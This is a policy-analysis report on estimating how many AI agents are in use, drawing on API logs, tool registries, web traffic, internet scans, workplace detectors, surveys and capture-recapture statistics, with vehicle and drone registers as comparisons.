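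Anthropic had Claude judge whether a human was involved in each of 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its API, based on the surrounding instructions and conversation. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of them. When Anthropic checked these judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes reported a human when there was none. At least about a quarter of the calls therefore came from agents working without a human. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), so this method works best on the agents a regulator probably cares about most. However, it can't show whether an action was real, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were tests.

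Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it could not reliably connect the insurer's twelve requests. It sampled tool calls, so an agent that edits files 200 times is 200 times as likely to appear as one that sends a single email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of the agents could be much lower. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it makes the product. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 of these sessions, from about 235,000 people. A model company can therefore count sessions in its own products, but it can count only requests from the products its customers build.

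### Users, tokens and running time

The figure that companies publish most readily is the number of users. Codex had more than 5 million a week by June 2026, according to Nayar (2026), in *OpenAI Launches New Codex Tools For Non-Developers*, and Johnston and colleagues put its growth since January at more than fivefold. But the number of users is a poor guide to the amount of agent work, as their comparison of Codex with ChatGPT shows:

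| Accounts, 28 days to 11 June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The amount of work can also grow while the number of users stays the same. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative, and suggest tracking measures such as running time and how many agents each person runs at once.

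Running time is probably the most useful of these measures for a regulator because it converts directly into a number of agents. Johnston and colleagues measured it by adding up the time between each request and its response, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes, when the agent was usually waiting for its user. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of running time a day, an average of about three agents running at once over 24 hours.

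The same division works for a whole company. If five million people each used half an hour of agent running time a day, that would be 2.5 million hours, or an average of about 104,000 agents running at once. A model company could calculate this for its own products from logs it already has. Johnston and colleagues left out turns that ran as part of automated scripts, but a regulator would want to count them because there may be nobody watching.

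They also counted how many agents each person had running at the same time. Two turns counted as simultaneous if they were in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one agent running, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more at some point. OpenAI's staff are not typical, because they have no limits on use and know the product well. But if people at other firms start running as many agents at once, the number of agents will rise much faster than the number of people who use them.

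No single company's traffic is a fair sample of all agent use, so extrapolating from any one source would give a distorted picture of the economy. *How are AI agents used?* compares several sources. Computing and mathematical work made up 30% of queries to Comet, the browser agent from the search company Perplexity, 52% of use on Anthropic's API, and 92% of MCP server downloads. The sources measure different things, and not all of the traffic came from agents, but most of the variation probably reflects differences in who the customers are.

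### Counting tools

Many tools are public, which is an advantage over model companies' logs. For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute searched for every public MCP server from the protocol's release in November 2024 to February 2026.

Most of the servers came from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Stein searched it for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, the site's version of a bookmark. He added servers from Smithery, a registry of such programs, and checked two popular lists for any he had missed, which gave him 73,338 candidates. He then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code based on each project's description, and to extract the tools each remaining server offered. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine each.

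The model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. The model also matched each tool to a task in the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning classified samples of 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time on the three groups and 78% or less on the type of work. The results could easily be off by several percentage points, though not every disagreement is the model's mistake.

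About 67% of the tools were for software and other IT work. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Monthly downloads of all servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

These figures are good evidence that agents increasingly take actions rather than just look up information, but much weaker evidence of how many agents there are.

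Download counts don't show how often a tool is used. An insurer that installs a tool once and uses it a million times adds one download, while a developer who reinstalls it on a new virtual machine every morning adds hundreds a year. Tools that run on a provider's server and ready-made connectors inside chatbots need no download. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth. For those, he had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If the insurer downloads a server with one tool for reading files and three for changing them, but only reads files, he would still count three uses of action tools. The rise to 65% may therefore partly reflect how developers package their tools.

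Stein could check the downloads against one record of actual use, from Smithery. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there and 90% of downloads, so the download figures skew somewhat towards software developers.

Stein tried the method on payments as part of the institute's work with the Bank of England. Financial authorities wanted early signs that agents were starting to move money. The model rated each server on a scale from no payment functions to full control over payments, and six human checkers agreed with its ratings 83% of the time. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

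That is a 34-fold increase. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with the rest. The count of servers doesn't show how much money agents moved, or whether they moved any.

The method's main strength is early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude and eight months before OpenAI built one into ChatGPT. A regulator who saw payment tools spreading in the same way would know which companies to ask for transaction data.

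Tracking agents through public tools may not work for long. An agent can use the same browser-control tool to book a flight or empty a bank account, so a list of tools reveals little about what agents are doing. Agents also increasingly help to write the tools. The share of new tool servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start making their own tools as needed, those tools may never appear in public. Companies' private tools are already missing from the data.

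### Counting visits to websites

Cloudflare's network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, so it can observe far more traffic than any single site can. At its 2025 peak, it handled more than 129 million requests a second. IBM's *The web's top user?* reported Cloudflare figures showing that bots made 57.6% of requests in June 2026 and humans 42.4%. In a Cloudflare post, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe this as "agent traffic" passing half of all traffic.

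That label is misleading, because most bots are not agents. A bot is any automated visitor, including a search engine's crawler. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June were to collect training data for AI models. Crawlers that mix search, training and agent use made over 36% of requests, which leaves at most 12% for everything else. An agent fetching a page for a user would be in one of the last two groups, and Cloudflare often can't tell which requests in the mixed group are for a user.

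Other companies' figures don't settle the matter. The security firm Imperva reported that bots made up 53% of traffic in 2025, but Digital Applied (2026) points out that Imperva counts all web traffic, including calls from apps, while Cloudflare counts only requests for web pages. Akamai, which runs a network similar to Cloudflare's, separates agents from other AI bots. Around the end of 2025 it found that AI bot traffic had grown by 185 million requests a day while agent traffic had fallen, so a regulator who used all AI bot traffic to track agents would have got the direction of change wrong.

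Counting requests also overstates the number of agents. Sandi Besen, an IBM researcher, gave the example of a research agent that runs about 20 searches to answer one question. Suppose people look up the answers to 95 questions themselves, with one request each, and give five more questions to agents that make 20 requests per question. The agents would account for 51% of the traffic and 5% of the questions.

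A request's origin does not show where the agent's user is. According to PPC Land, the German and Dutch regions that lead their countries for bot traffic have far more data centres than expected for their populations.

### Recognising an agent from its behaviour

A website could count agents more directly if it could recognise them. Some agents sign their requests, but most sites have to rely on indirect evidence. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how well sites can recognise agents this way.

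Researchers built a seven-page website with forms, buttons and a short quiz. Six agents each went through it 30 times. Three were open-source systems (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thirty people also went through it, and three ordinary web crawlers made 30 visits each. The site recorded the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, the information browsers sent with each request, and all mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers then trained a classifier on 29 of each visitor's runs and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every run had served as the test.

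| Evidence from the whole visit | Visits classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| Connection details | 23.3% |
| Information sent with each request | 18.0% |
| Timing | 14.3% |
| Mouse and keyboard activity | 0% |
| All four together | 0% |

The perfect score depends on mouse and keyboard activity over a complete visit. After three requests, the classifier scored only a little over 60% on a scale that penalises both missed and false identifications. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had almost the same connection details and request information, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from either. Timing separated the three fairly well, but only over a whole visit.

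A sample of 30 people is also too small to rule out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 10% of people would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 without a mistake. When agents are rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If agents make 100 of a site's 10,000 visits, and the classifier flags all of those plus 2% of the human visits, it will count 298 agent visits. All 30 people also used the same laptop, so some of the technical evidence may have identified the laptop rather than its users. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the details most likely to depend on the machine, which made the connection and request evidence slightly less accurate but left the combined score at 100%.

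The researchers did not test their method on new versions of the agents or on agents that deliberately imitate people, and they acknowledge that it would fail against perfect imitation. A count based on this method would therefore be least accurate for agents whose owners want to hide them. An agent that works inside its user's own browser can also look much like the user, even when no one intends to deceive.

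Closer observation would reduce some of these errors but intrude on everyone else's privacy. To identify agents by their mouse movements, a garage's website would have to record those of all its customers. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people which found that browsing behaviour removes 78% to 85% of a person's anonymity within a minute. That seems a large loss of privacy for a garage to impose just to help a regulator count agents. Even a correct identification gives only the type of agent, not how many agents of that type are visiting.

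### Totals a regulator could demand

A regulator could get most of the information in these records from a few large companies, and may already have the power to require it. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to submit data. Voluntary requests would be quicker, but the companies that agree may differ from those that refuse. The European Union's strictest rules for online platforms apply only above 45 million users, and a similar threshold could spare small firms.

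| Company | Total it could report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model company, for its own agents | Sessions, running hours and the peak number running | Agents that customers build |
| Model company, for its API | Requests with tool calls, by industry and country | No grouping of requests into runs |
| Provider of a sensitive tool, such as payments | Calls from software, and the money moved | Tools that users run themselves |
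| Website network | Requests from agents that identify themselves | Agents that look like people |

Companies might object that figures by industry or country would help their competitors. A regulator could address most of this concern by publishing only totals across companies, but so few companies would contribute to each total that any of them could subtract its own figure and learn a lot about the others.

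Adding the totals together can also count the same agent run more than once. Suppose the insurer buys its claims system from a software vendor. The system runs on one company's model, uses a second company's model to read photographs, and visits a garage's website for every claim. The vendor, both model companies and the network that handles traffic to the garages' websites could each truthfully report 3,000 agent runs a day, and a regulator who added up their reports would get 12,000.

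Some of this double counting is easy to avoid. The vendor, the model companies and the website network record the same run at different points, so the regulator should count at one point and use the other records only as checks. It would still need a rule for models that involve more than one company. Stein and colleagues mention Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts. If both companies report its use, every run is counted twice, which the regulator could prevent by requiring only the host to report.

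Runs that use two companies' models are harder to deal with. If one company reports ten million runs and another six million, the true total could be anywhere from ten million, if every run at the smaller company also used the larger one, to 16 million, if none did. The correct figure is:

total = runs at A + runs at B − runs that used both

Neither model company can observe how many runs use both companies' models. The vendors and other firms that build agents can, because their software sends the requests to both. A regulator could ask a sample of these firms how many of their runs use more than one model company. If the first company handled 10 million runs and the second 6 million, and a quarter of the first company's runs also used the second, the overlap would be 2.5 million and the total 13.5 million. The regulator would have to repeat the survey regularly, because the overlap will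 grow if more firms combine models. If it used an old overlap figure, it would report growth in the number of agents when firms had only added a second model to existing agents.

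## Scans, surveys and statistical estimates of unregistered agents

Company records leave out agents that run on private hardware and can't reliably identify agents that look like people. Nobody has a list of these agents, so a regulator would have to estimate their number from the ones that searches find.

### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

The best-known search was for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read email, run commands and control a browser. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and message it through apps such as WhatsApp. It suddenly became popular in the last week of January 2026, the same week its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw.

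Each OpenClaw installation has a control page, normally on port 18789 (a port is a numbered channel on a networked computer). A scanner sends a connection request to that port at every public internet address. If something answers, the scanner requests the page and checks for a title such as "Moltbot Control". Censys scans the internet continuously, and its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a rise from about 1,000 installations to 21,639 in under a week.

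Other security firms soon published their own counts. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports about 17,500 installations, found by searching for page titles on any port. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes the firm Bitsight's daily scans of the default port. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 installations in the first 24 hours of scanning. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's total had passed 135,000 by 12 February. Two later sources, CyberDesserts's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), used search engines that index internet-connected machines.

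| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages with either of two titles | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Pages with any of three titles | About 17,500 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Everything found on the default port over 13 days | Over 30,000 |
| Constantinescu, citing SecurityScorecard | 12 February | Running total | Over 135,000 |
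| CyberDesserts, using Censys | 31 March | The default port and three nearby ones | 63,070 |
| Cyera, using Shodan | May | Public-facing servers | About 65,000 |
| Cyera, using ZoomEye | May | Public-facing servers | About 180,000 |

Much of the variation comes from the methods. Cruz's total includes installations that were online for a day and then disappeared, so it measures neither how many were running at one time nor how many were started. Totals also depend on whether a scan counts installations or internet addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the first 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard found shared 28,663 addresses.

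The choice of ports to scan may matter most. Hunt.io found only 47.3% of installations on the default port and nearly all the others on the two ports that ordinary websites use. This casts doubt on CyberDesserts' conclusion that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, because CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's total with a Censys search of four ports. If the default port still had 47.3% of installations in March, the Censys search implies a total of about 133,000, which would be almost no fall. That share may have changed, but the two figures are weak evidence of a decline.

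### Why scans miss machines behind firewalls

During set-up, the owner of an OpenClaw agent chooses where it can accept connections from. The "local only" option limits these to the same computer, and another option limits them to a private network. A firewall can also discard requests from outside, as most home routers do by default. In all these cases the scanner gets no useful reply, much as if OpenClaw were not there. The agent still works because it makes its own outgoing connections to the model company and the messaging app.

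Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it had found, and 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies and only 20 to ordinary internet providers. Yet Cruz mentions that many enthusiasts bought a Mac Mini specifically to run OpenClaw, presumably at home. Censys also warns of "visibility bias", because some owners use a relay service that hides the machine's address.

Scan results therefore can't simply be scaled up to a total. Censys' count implies about 216,000 installations if one in ten was exposed on 31 January, and about 2.2 million if one in a hundred was. No one seems to have measured that share. It can also change quickly, because when an owner follows security advice and closes the port, the agent drops out of the count but keeps running.

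### Searching computers inside firms

An employer doesn't have this problem, because it controls the computers. The simplest method is to ask employees. CyberDesserts reports that in March, Chinese authorities told bank employees to declare any OpenClaw installations for a security review.

Software can look for agents that nobody has declared. In their November study *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built and tested a program for Windows laptops that checks every hour which software is connected to a known AI service and whether that software is also running commands. It also looks for settings files, installed products and traces of recent use, but doesn't read prompts or documents.

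Ordinary installers and programming tools also run commands while connected to the internet, so that behavior alone isn't enough to identify an agent. To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 simple agents that contacted AI services, or stand-ins for them, and ran harmless commands. They also set up nine ordinary workloads, three of which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to something other than AI. They ran everything on one laptop, five times with a standard user's permissions and five times with an administrator's.

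The detector found all 12 agents in most runs as a standard user, and 11 when run as an administrator. It flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour found nine and ten of the agents, and each wrongly flagged four of the workloads.

These results show that the idea works, but Canale and Soulis say the results make the detector look better than it is, because they had corrected it after it failed some of the same tests and they scanned within seconds of each agent starting. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the standard-user detection rate runs from 74% to 100%. In three further tests, the detector missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

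Timing causes the most trouble for counting. One agent connected to its model only now and then, and the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. If such an agent worked all day, and each scan had the same independent chance of finding it, eight hourly scans would find it about 98% of the time. But repeated scans don't help with an agent in a virtual machine, which the detector misses every time. They also don't help much with an agent that keeps one connection open to certain AI services, because Windows keeps the record of which service the connection belongs to for no more than about five minutes, and an hourly scan usually comes too late. A firm therefore can't correct its total with a single multiplier.

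Canale and Soulis don't estimate how common unapproved agents are, but they propose a field trial in a real company as the next step. They cite a security vendor's finding that companies know of roughly a third of the AI they use, but the figure is based on the vendor's own customers and includes AI other than agents.

A regulator could ask a random sample of firms to run a detector and report only totals. The regulator would have to allow time for employers to inform and consult their staff, which French law requires in larger firms. Even if the detector read no content, its hourly results for one laptop would show when the user works with an agent.

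### What business surveys ask

A telephone or online survey is cheaper and can reach firms that would never install a detector. But most official surveys cover AI in general, and the U.S. Census Bureau's question lists "virtual agents" only as one of several examples.

Statistics Canada's *Business conditions in Canada, second quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year, and that 28.2% of those had used "virtual agents or chat bots". That is about 5% of all businesses, but the category covers both a shop with a chatbot on its website and a company whose agents pay invoices. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 17% of businesses used language models to generate text, which could mean anything from drafting emails to running many agents.

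The British government's *AI Adoption Research* asked about agents in early 2025, but its estimate that about 1% of businesses used them rests on very few firms. Of the 3,500 businesses interviewed, 645 had adopted AI, and 7% of those, or about 45, used agents. The study also warns that it gives no insight into "shadow AI" that staff use without approval, because the interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology.

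American data suggest a large gap between the AI use that firms report and the use that workers report. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms, employing about 32% of staff, used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey said they used generative AI for work. The surveys asked different questions, but it seems likely that managers don't know about, or don't report, much of their staff's AI use.

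Low response rates add another error. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), summarizing the same Census data, report a response rate of around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses. In a sample that large, chance alone would move the 18% by only a few tenths of a point. But if only 12% of the businesses that didn't respond used AI, the true figure would be 12.6%. Statisticians can adjust for the size and industry of the firms that didn't respond, but not for firms ignoring the survey because AI doesn't interest them.

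*Measuring Agents in Production* asked much better questions about agents but relied on volunteers. Its researchers advertised a 47-question survey at a Berkeley summit and a meetup, through an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They received 306 valid responses, 86 of which described agents in production or pilot use. For 20 longer case studies, they started with teams they knew at large technology companies and worked outwards. These are sensible ways to learn how people build agents, but nobody knows how likely any given team was to take part, and the researchers say their results aren't "fixed prevalence estimates".

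A regulator could add a question on the number of agents to an official survey, but a few giant firms could make the estimate unreliable. Suppose it sampled one firm in a hundred and multiplied the answers by 100. The 500,000 agents Microsoft found internally would add 50 million to the estimate if Microsoft were in the sample and nothing if it weren't. The usual solution is to survey every very large firm and sample only the rest. The question would also have to define an agent, and an IT department could probably count agents defined as "a saved set-up that ran at least once last month".

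### Estimating the unseen from two lists

When no list is complete, the overlap between two incomplete ones can indicate how many agents are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. The formula is:

estimate = first list × second list ÷ overlap

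Suppose an internet scan finds 40,000 agents, a search of company computers finds 25,000, and 5,000 are in both. The company search found 5,000 of the 40,000 agents in the scan, or one in eight. If it also found one in eight of all agents, there are 200,000 in total. The two lists contain 60,000 different agents, so another 140,000 would be on neither.

The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 195,000 to 205,000. That precision is misleading because it holds only if four assumptions are true. In the table, the real population is always 200,000 and the lists are always the same size.

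| Assumption | Example of a failure | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable population | New agents replace half of the old ones between searches | 2,500 | 400,000 |
| Independent lists | The second searcher gets tips from the first | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Equal chance of being found | Both searches can find only the same 50,000 agents | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct matching | The analyst misses one match in five | 4,000 | 250,000 |

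The first assumption rules out counting running instances this way. If most runs last minutes, two searches an hour apart will find almost none of the same instances, and the estimate will be far too high. Installations and saved set-ups last longer, although even OpenClaw installations appeared and disappeared within days.

Dependence between the lists can bias the estimate either way. Two internet scanners tend to find the same badly secured cloud servers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A register and a search for unapproved agents have the opposite problem, because firms may register the agents they have approved, and the search deliberately excludes them. The overlap could then be close to zero and the estimate enormous, even if the two lists together contained every agent.

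Unequal chances of being found are probably the worst problem when counting agents. In the table's example, the method gives exactly the right number of agents within reach of the searches, but no indication that three times as many are out of reach. Unequal chances make the estimate too low when the same agents are easy to find in both searches, and too high when each search is good at finding what the other misses.

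Matching errors can also make the estimate too high or too low. If an agent's address or identifier changes before the second search, the analyst may count it as two agents and overestimate the total. If a cloud company has given the agent's old address to another customer who also runs OpenClaw, the analyst may treat two installations as one and underestimate the total.

Cyera reported totals for May from Shodan and ZoomEye but not the overlap between them, and the estimate depends heavily on that overlap. If 60,000 of the 65,000 servers in Shodan were also in ZoomEye, the formula would give 195,000 exposed servers. If only 30,000 were in both, it would give 390,000.

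The computer scientists Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles used this method on the web in 1998. They compared the results of several search engines and estimated from the overlap that the web had at least 320 million indexable pages. No engine covered much more than a third of them. Lawrence and Giles called the estimate a lower bound because search engines tend to find the same popular pages. Scanners similarly tend to find the same exposed servers.

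A third list can reveal some of the dependence between the other two. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman used several lists, from sources such as the police and charities, to estimate the scale of modern slavery in Britain. The lists contained 2,744 potential victims, and he estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000. His model allowed for pairs of lists that overlapped more or less than chance would predict. But extra lists don't help count people, or agents, that have no chance of appearing on any list.

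### Estimates a regulator could use

A better solution is to make one of the lists a random sample. If every agent has the same chance of being in the sample, it doesn't matter that some are more likely to be on the other list. Census offices use a similar method when they resurvey randomly chosen areas to find people the census missed.

A regulator with a register of agents could do the same. Suppose it audits a random sample of firms and finds 400 agents in use, 100 of which are on the register. The register then covers about 25% of agents, so if it has 50,000 live entries, about 200,000 agents are in use. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 170,000 to 240,000 if the agents were sampled independently, but it would be wider in practice because agents in the same firm tend to be either all registered or all missing. The estimate would be good enough for planning, and the audit would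 also show which industries ignore the register.

How often to repeat an estimate depends on how fast the population is growing. ONS figures show that the share of British firms using AI rose from 21% to 29% in the year to June 2026. At that rate, an estimate would be about 8% too low after three months and 15% after six. The government's telephone survey found that the share doubled in a year, which would make an estimate about 16% too low after three months. A quarterly survey would therefore be adequate for the share of firms that use agents. An audit of coverage costs more and could be done annually, and again whenever the registration rules change.

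Exposed installations of a named product need to be counted much more often. The number of exposed OpenClaw installations grew about twentyfold in under a week. Daily scans are practical, since each of Bitsight's took only a few hours. Scanners also need updating as the software changes. Censys' search at the end of January used OpenClaw's two earlier names but not its new one, and Canale and Soulis found that the service addresses and settings files their detector relies on change monthly.

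These methods would not produce a usable figure for agents on home computers or agents that people deliberately hide. Household surveys could help count the first group, if people know they are running an agent. Someone who uses agents for fraud would avoid both the register and the audit, so the estimate would be the same however many such agents there were.

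## Vehicle and drone registration

Car registers cover nearly every car on the road, even though drivers have good reasons to avoid registering, such as tax and speeding fines. Drone registers are newer and much less complete. Comparing the two helps show which parts of registration could work for AI agents.

### How a car stays on the register

A new car in Britain has a unique 17-character identification number, which the manufacturer stamps into the body. Before anyone drives the car away, the dealer registers it with the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which links the stamped number to the registration number on the plates and to a keeper, the person responsible for the car. Anyone nearby can read the plates. If a thief changes them, a police officer can still check the number on the body.

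From then on, the keeper must either keep the car taxed or declare it off the road. The tax needs renewing at least once a year, though it renews automatically for keepers who pay by Direct Debit. Even owners who are exempt from the tax have to apply for a licence. An off-road declaration lasts until someone taxes, sells or scraps the car. Officials also compare the register with a database of insurance policies to find cars without cover.

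A register could most easily lose track of a car when someone sells it. Since October 2014, vehicle tax has ended automatically at a sale, and the buyer has to tax the car again before driving it. The seller has a financial reason to report the sale, because the DVLA refunds the remaining months of tax once it learns of the sale.

Cameras and patrols find many of the cars that these checks miss. Officials clamped more than 150,000 untaxed vehicles in 2025, according to DM News' *'Do it today'*.

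### How many cars escape

The British government measures vehicle tax evasion with a roadside survey that doesn't rely on owners to report it. In June and early July 2023, cameras at 269 sites read the plates of more than a million passing vehicles, and statisticians looked them up in the DVLA's records. *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) reports that 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed. The statisticians estimated how much untaxed vehicles are driven, partly from repeat sightings of the same vehicles, and used this to estimate that 498,000 vehicles, or 1.2% of all those that might use the roads, were untaxed.

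About 95% of the untaxed vehicles matched a DVLA record, and more than half had been untaxed for less than two months. If the other 5% were all unregistered, they would make up about one in 1,500 vehicles in traffic. The true share could be lower, because some were probably registered cars with invalid plates, or higher, because the survey can't detect a car with a copy of another car's valid plates.

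Small changes to the rules can greatly affect compliance. The share of vehicles that were untaxed rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2015, and the 2015 edition of *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* attributes most of the increase to the October 2014 reforms. These abolished the paper windscreen tax disc and ended a vehicle's tax whenever it was sold. In the 2023 survey, 22% of untaxed vehicles were officially between keepers, compared with 1% of taxed ones.

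Poor record-keeping can also look like evasion. The estimate fell from 1.9% in 2021 to 1.3% in 2023, but much of the fall seems to come from a data correction. When owners moved a personalised number plate from one car to another online, earlier surveys couldn't match the plate to the right record and assumed the car was untaxed. The 2023 figures are still the latest because the government has postponed the next survey, according to DfT's *Vehicles statistics*.

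### Recalls

An accurate register is especially useful when a manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault. Its factory records show the identification numbers of the cars with the faulty part, but not who owns those cars now. In the United States, manufacturers get the current owners' addresses from state registration records and write to the owners. The owner takes the car to a dealer for a free repair, which the dealer reports under the car's identification number.

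The completion rate is the number of cars repaired divided by the number recalled. American safety officials have put the average at about 75%. Some cars go unrepaired because the recall letter goes to an old address or the owner ignores it. Scrapped cars that are still on the register also lower the rate. If dealers repair 75,000 of 100,000 recalled cars, the rate is 75%, but if owners had already scrapped 10,000 of the cars, dealers have repaired 83% of those that still exist.

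To carry out a recall, a manufacturer needs a list of the affected cars and their owners' current addresses, but no one needs to know the total number of cars in the country.

### Deaths per mile

Road safety statistics need a total to divide by, but the usual one is miles driven. In 2023, 40,901 people died on American roads and vehicles travelled about 3.25 trillion miles, a rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles.

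The mileage comes mainly from traffic counts. If a counter on a three-mile stretch of road records an average of 20,000 vehicles a day, they travel 60,000 miles on it each day, or about 22 million a year. State highway departments do this for a large sample of roads, scale up the results by type of road, and add them together. The counts include unregistered cars and cars registered abroad.

Regulators could use a vehicle register to calculate deaths per registered vehicle, but this rate would count a taxi the same as a vintage car driven twice a year. Registers are more useful for breaking down deaths by the age and type of car. In countries with regular inspections, testers also record each car's mileage. A regulator who wanted an incident rate for AI agents that accounts for how much they are used would likewise need to measure their activity, which a list of agents would not provide.

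### The American drone register

Drones are a closer comparison to agents than cars are. They are cheap and easy to buy online, and most buyers of the first popular models had never dealt with an aviation regulator.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced its drone register in a hurry. It estimated that Americans had flown about 200,000 small drones for recreation in 2014 and would buy 1.6 million in 2015, about half of them in the last three months of the year. Reports of potentially unsafe flights had more than doubled since February. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) appeared on 16 December and took effect five days later, without the usual public consultation. It applied to drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. The FAA wanted to identify a drone's owner quickly after an incident and to teach new owners the rules before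 their first flight, and it didn't need a count of drones for either purpose.

Businesses had to register each drone separately for $5, while hobbyists paid $5 once and marked the same registration number on every drone they owned.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, challenged the rule and won in the D.C. Circuit case *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017). Under a 2012 law, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", a term that included recreational drones. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," wrote Judge Brett Kavanaugh. The FAA argued that older laws already required every aircraft to be registered and that it was only starting to enforce them against hobbyists. The court rejected this because the rule created new duties and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the agency.

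The FAA then offered hobbyists refunds and the chance to delete their entries, as Unmanned Aerial reported. Congress restored the rule in the annual defence bill in December 2017, almost seven months after the ruling. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018) recounts this history while rejecting Taylor's challenge to a separate rule on drone flights. In October 2018 Congress repealed the 2012 restriction. An agency that set up a register of AI agents without clear authority from its legislature could face a similar interruption.

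### What the drone total counts

In January 2018 the U.S. government announced that Americans had registered one million drones. Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S.-Registered Drones Now Number 1 Million* (2018) divided these into 878,000 hobbyists' drones and 122,000 others. But the 878,000 were almost certainly hobbyists, not drones, because hobbyists registered only once, however many drones they owned. The FAA's *External Marking Requirement for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2019) correctly counted hobbyist registrations as owners, reporting 936,957 by May 2018.

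FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* still mixes counts of aircraft and people. Its total of 837,513 "drones registered" in November 2025 adds 453,635 commercial drones to 371,334 recreational flyers and 12,544 paper registrations. That total is lower than the 2018 figure, even though the number of commercial drones had almost quadrupled. One reason is that registrations last three years, and none was old enough to have expired in January 2018.

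A separate FAA document, published in July 2026 with the agency's annual forecasts, gives lower figures for the end of 2025: 424,516 active commercial drones and about 323,000 recreational registrants. The FAA may have treated expired entries differently in the two sets of figures.

The FAA estimates how many drones hobbyists fly by combining the register with a survey. Its estimate for 2025 ranges from 410,000 to 1.93 million. The low figure is based only on people with a current registration, at an average of 1.16 drones each. The high figure uses the same average but includes everyone who has ever registered, as if none of them had given up flying.

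The FAA's best estimate is 1.55 million drones in its table and 1.59 million in its text. The FAA says it got the text figure by multiplying 296,277 registrants by 2.8 drones each and another 26,802 by 5.0, but that comes to only about 960,000. The published figure would fit an average of 4.9 drones per registrant, which appears elsewhere in the same document. Either the averages or the total seems to be wrong, and the difference between the published and recalculated totals is larger than the whole commercial register.

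### Evidence on compliance

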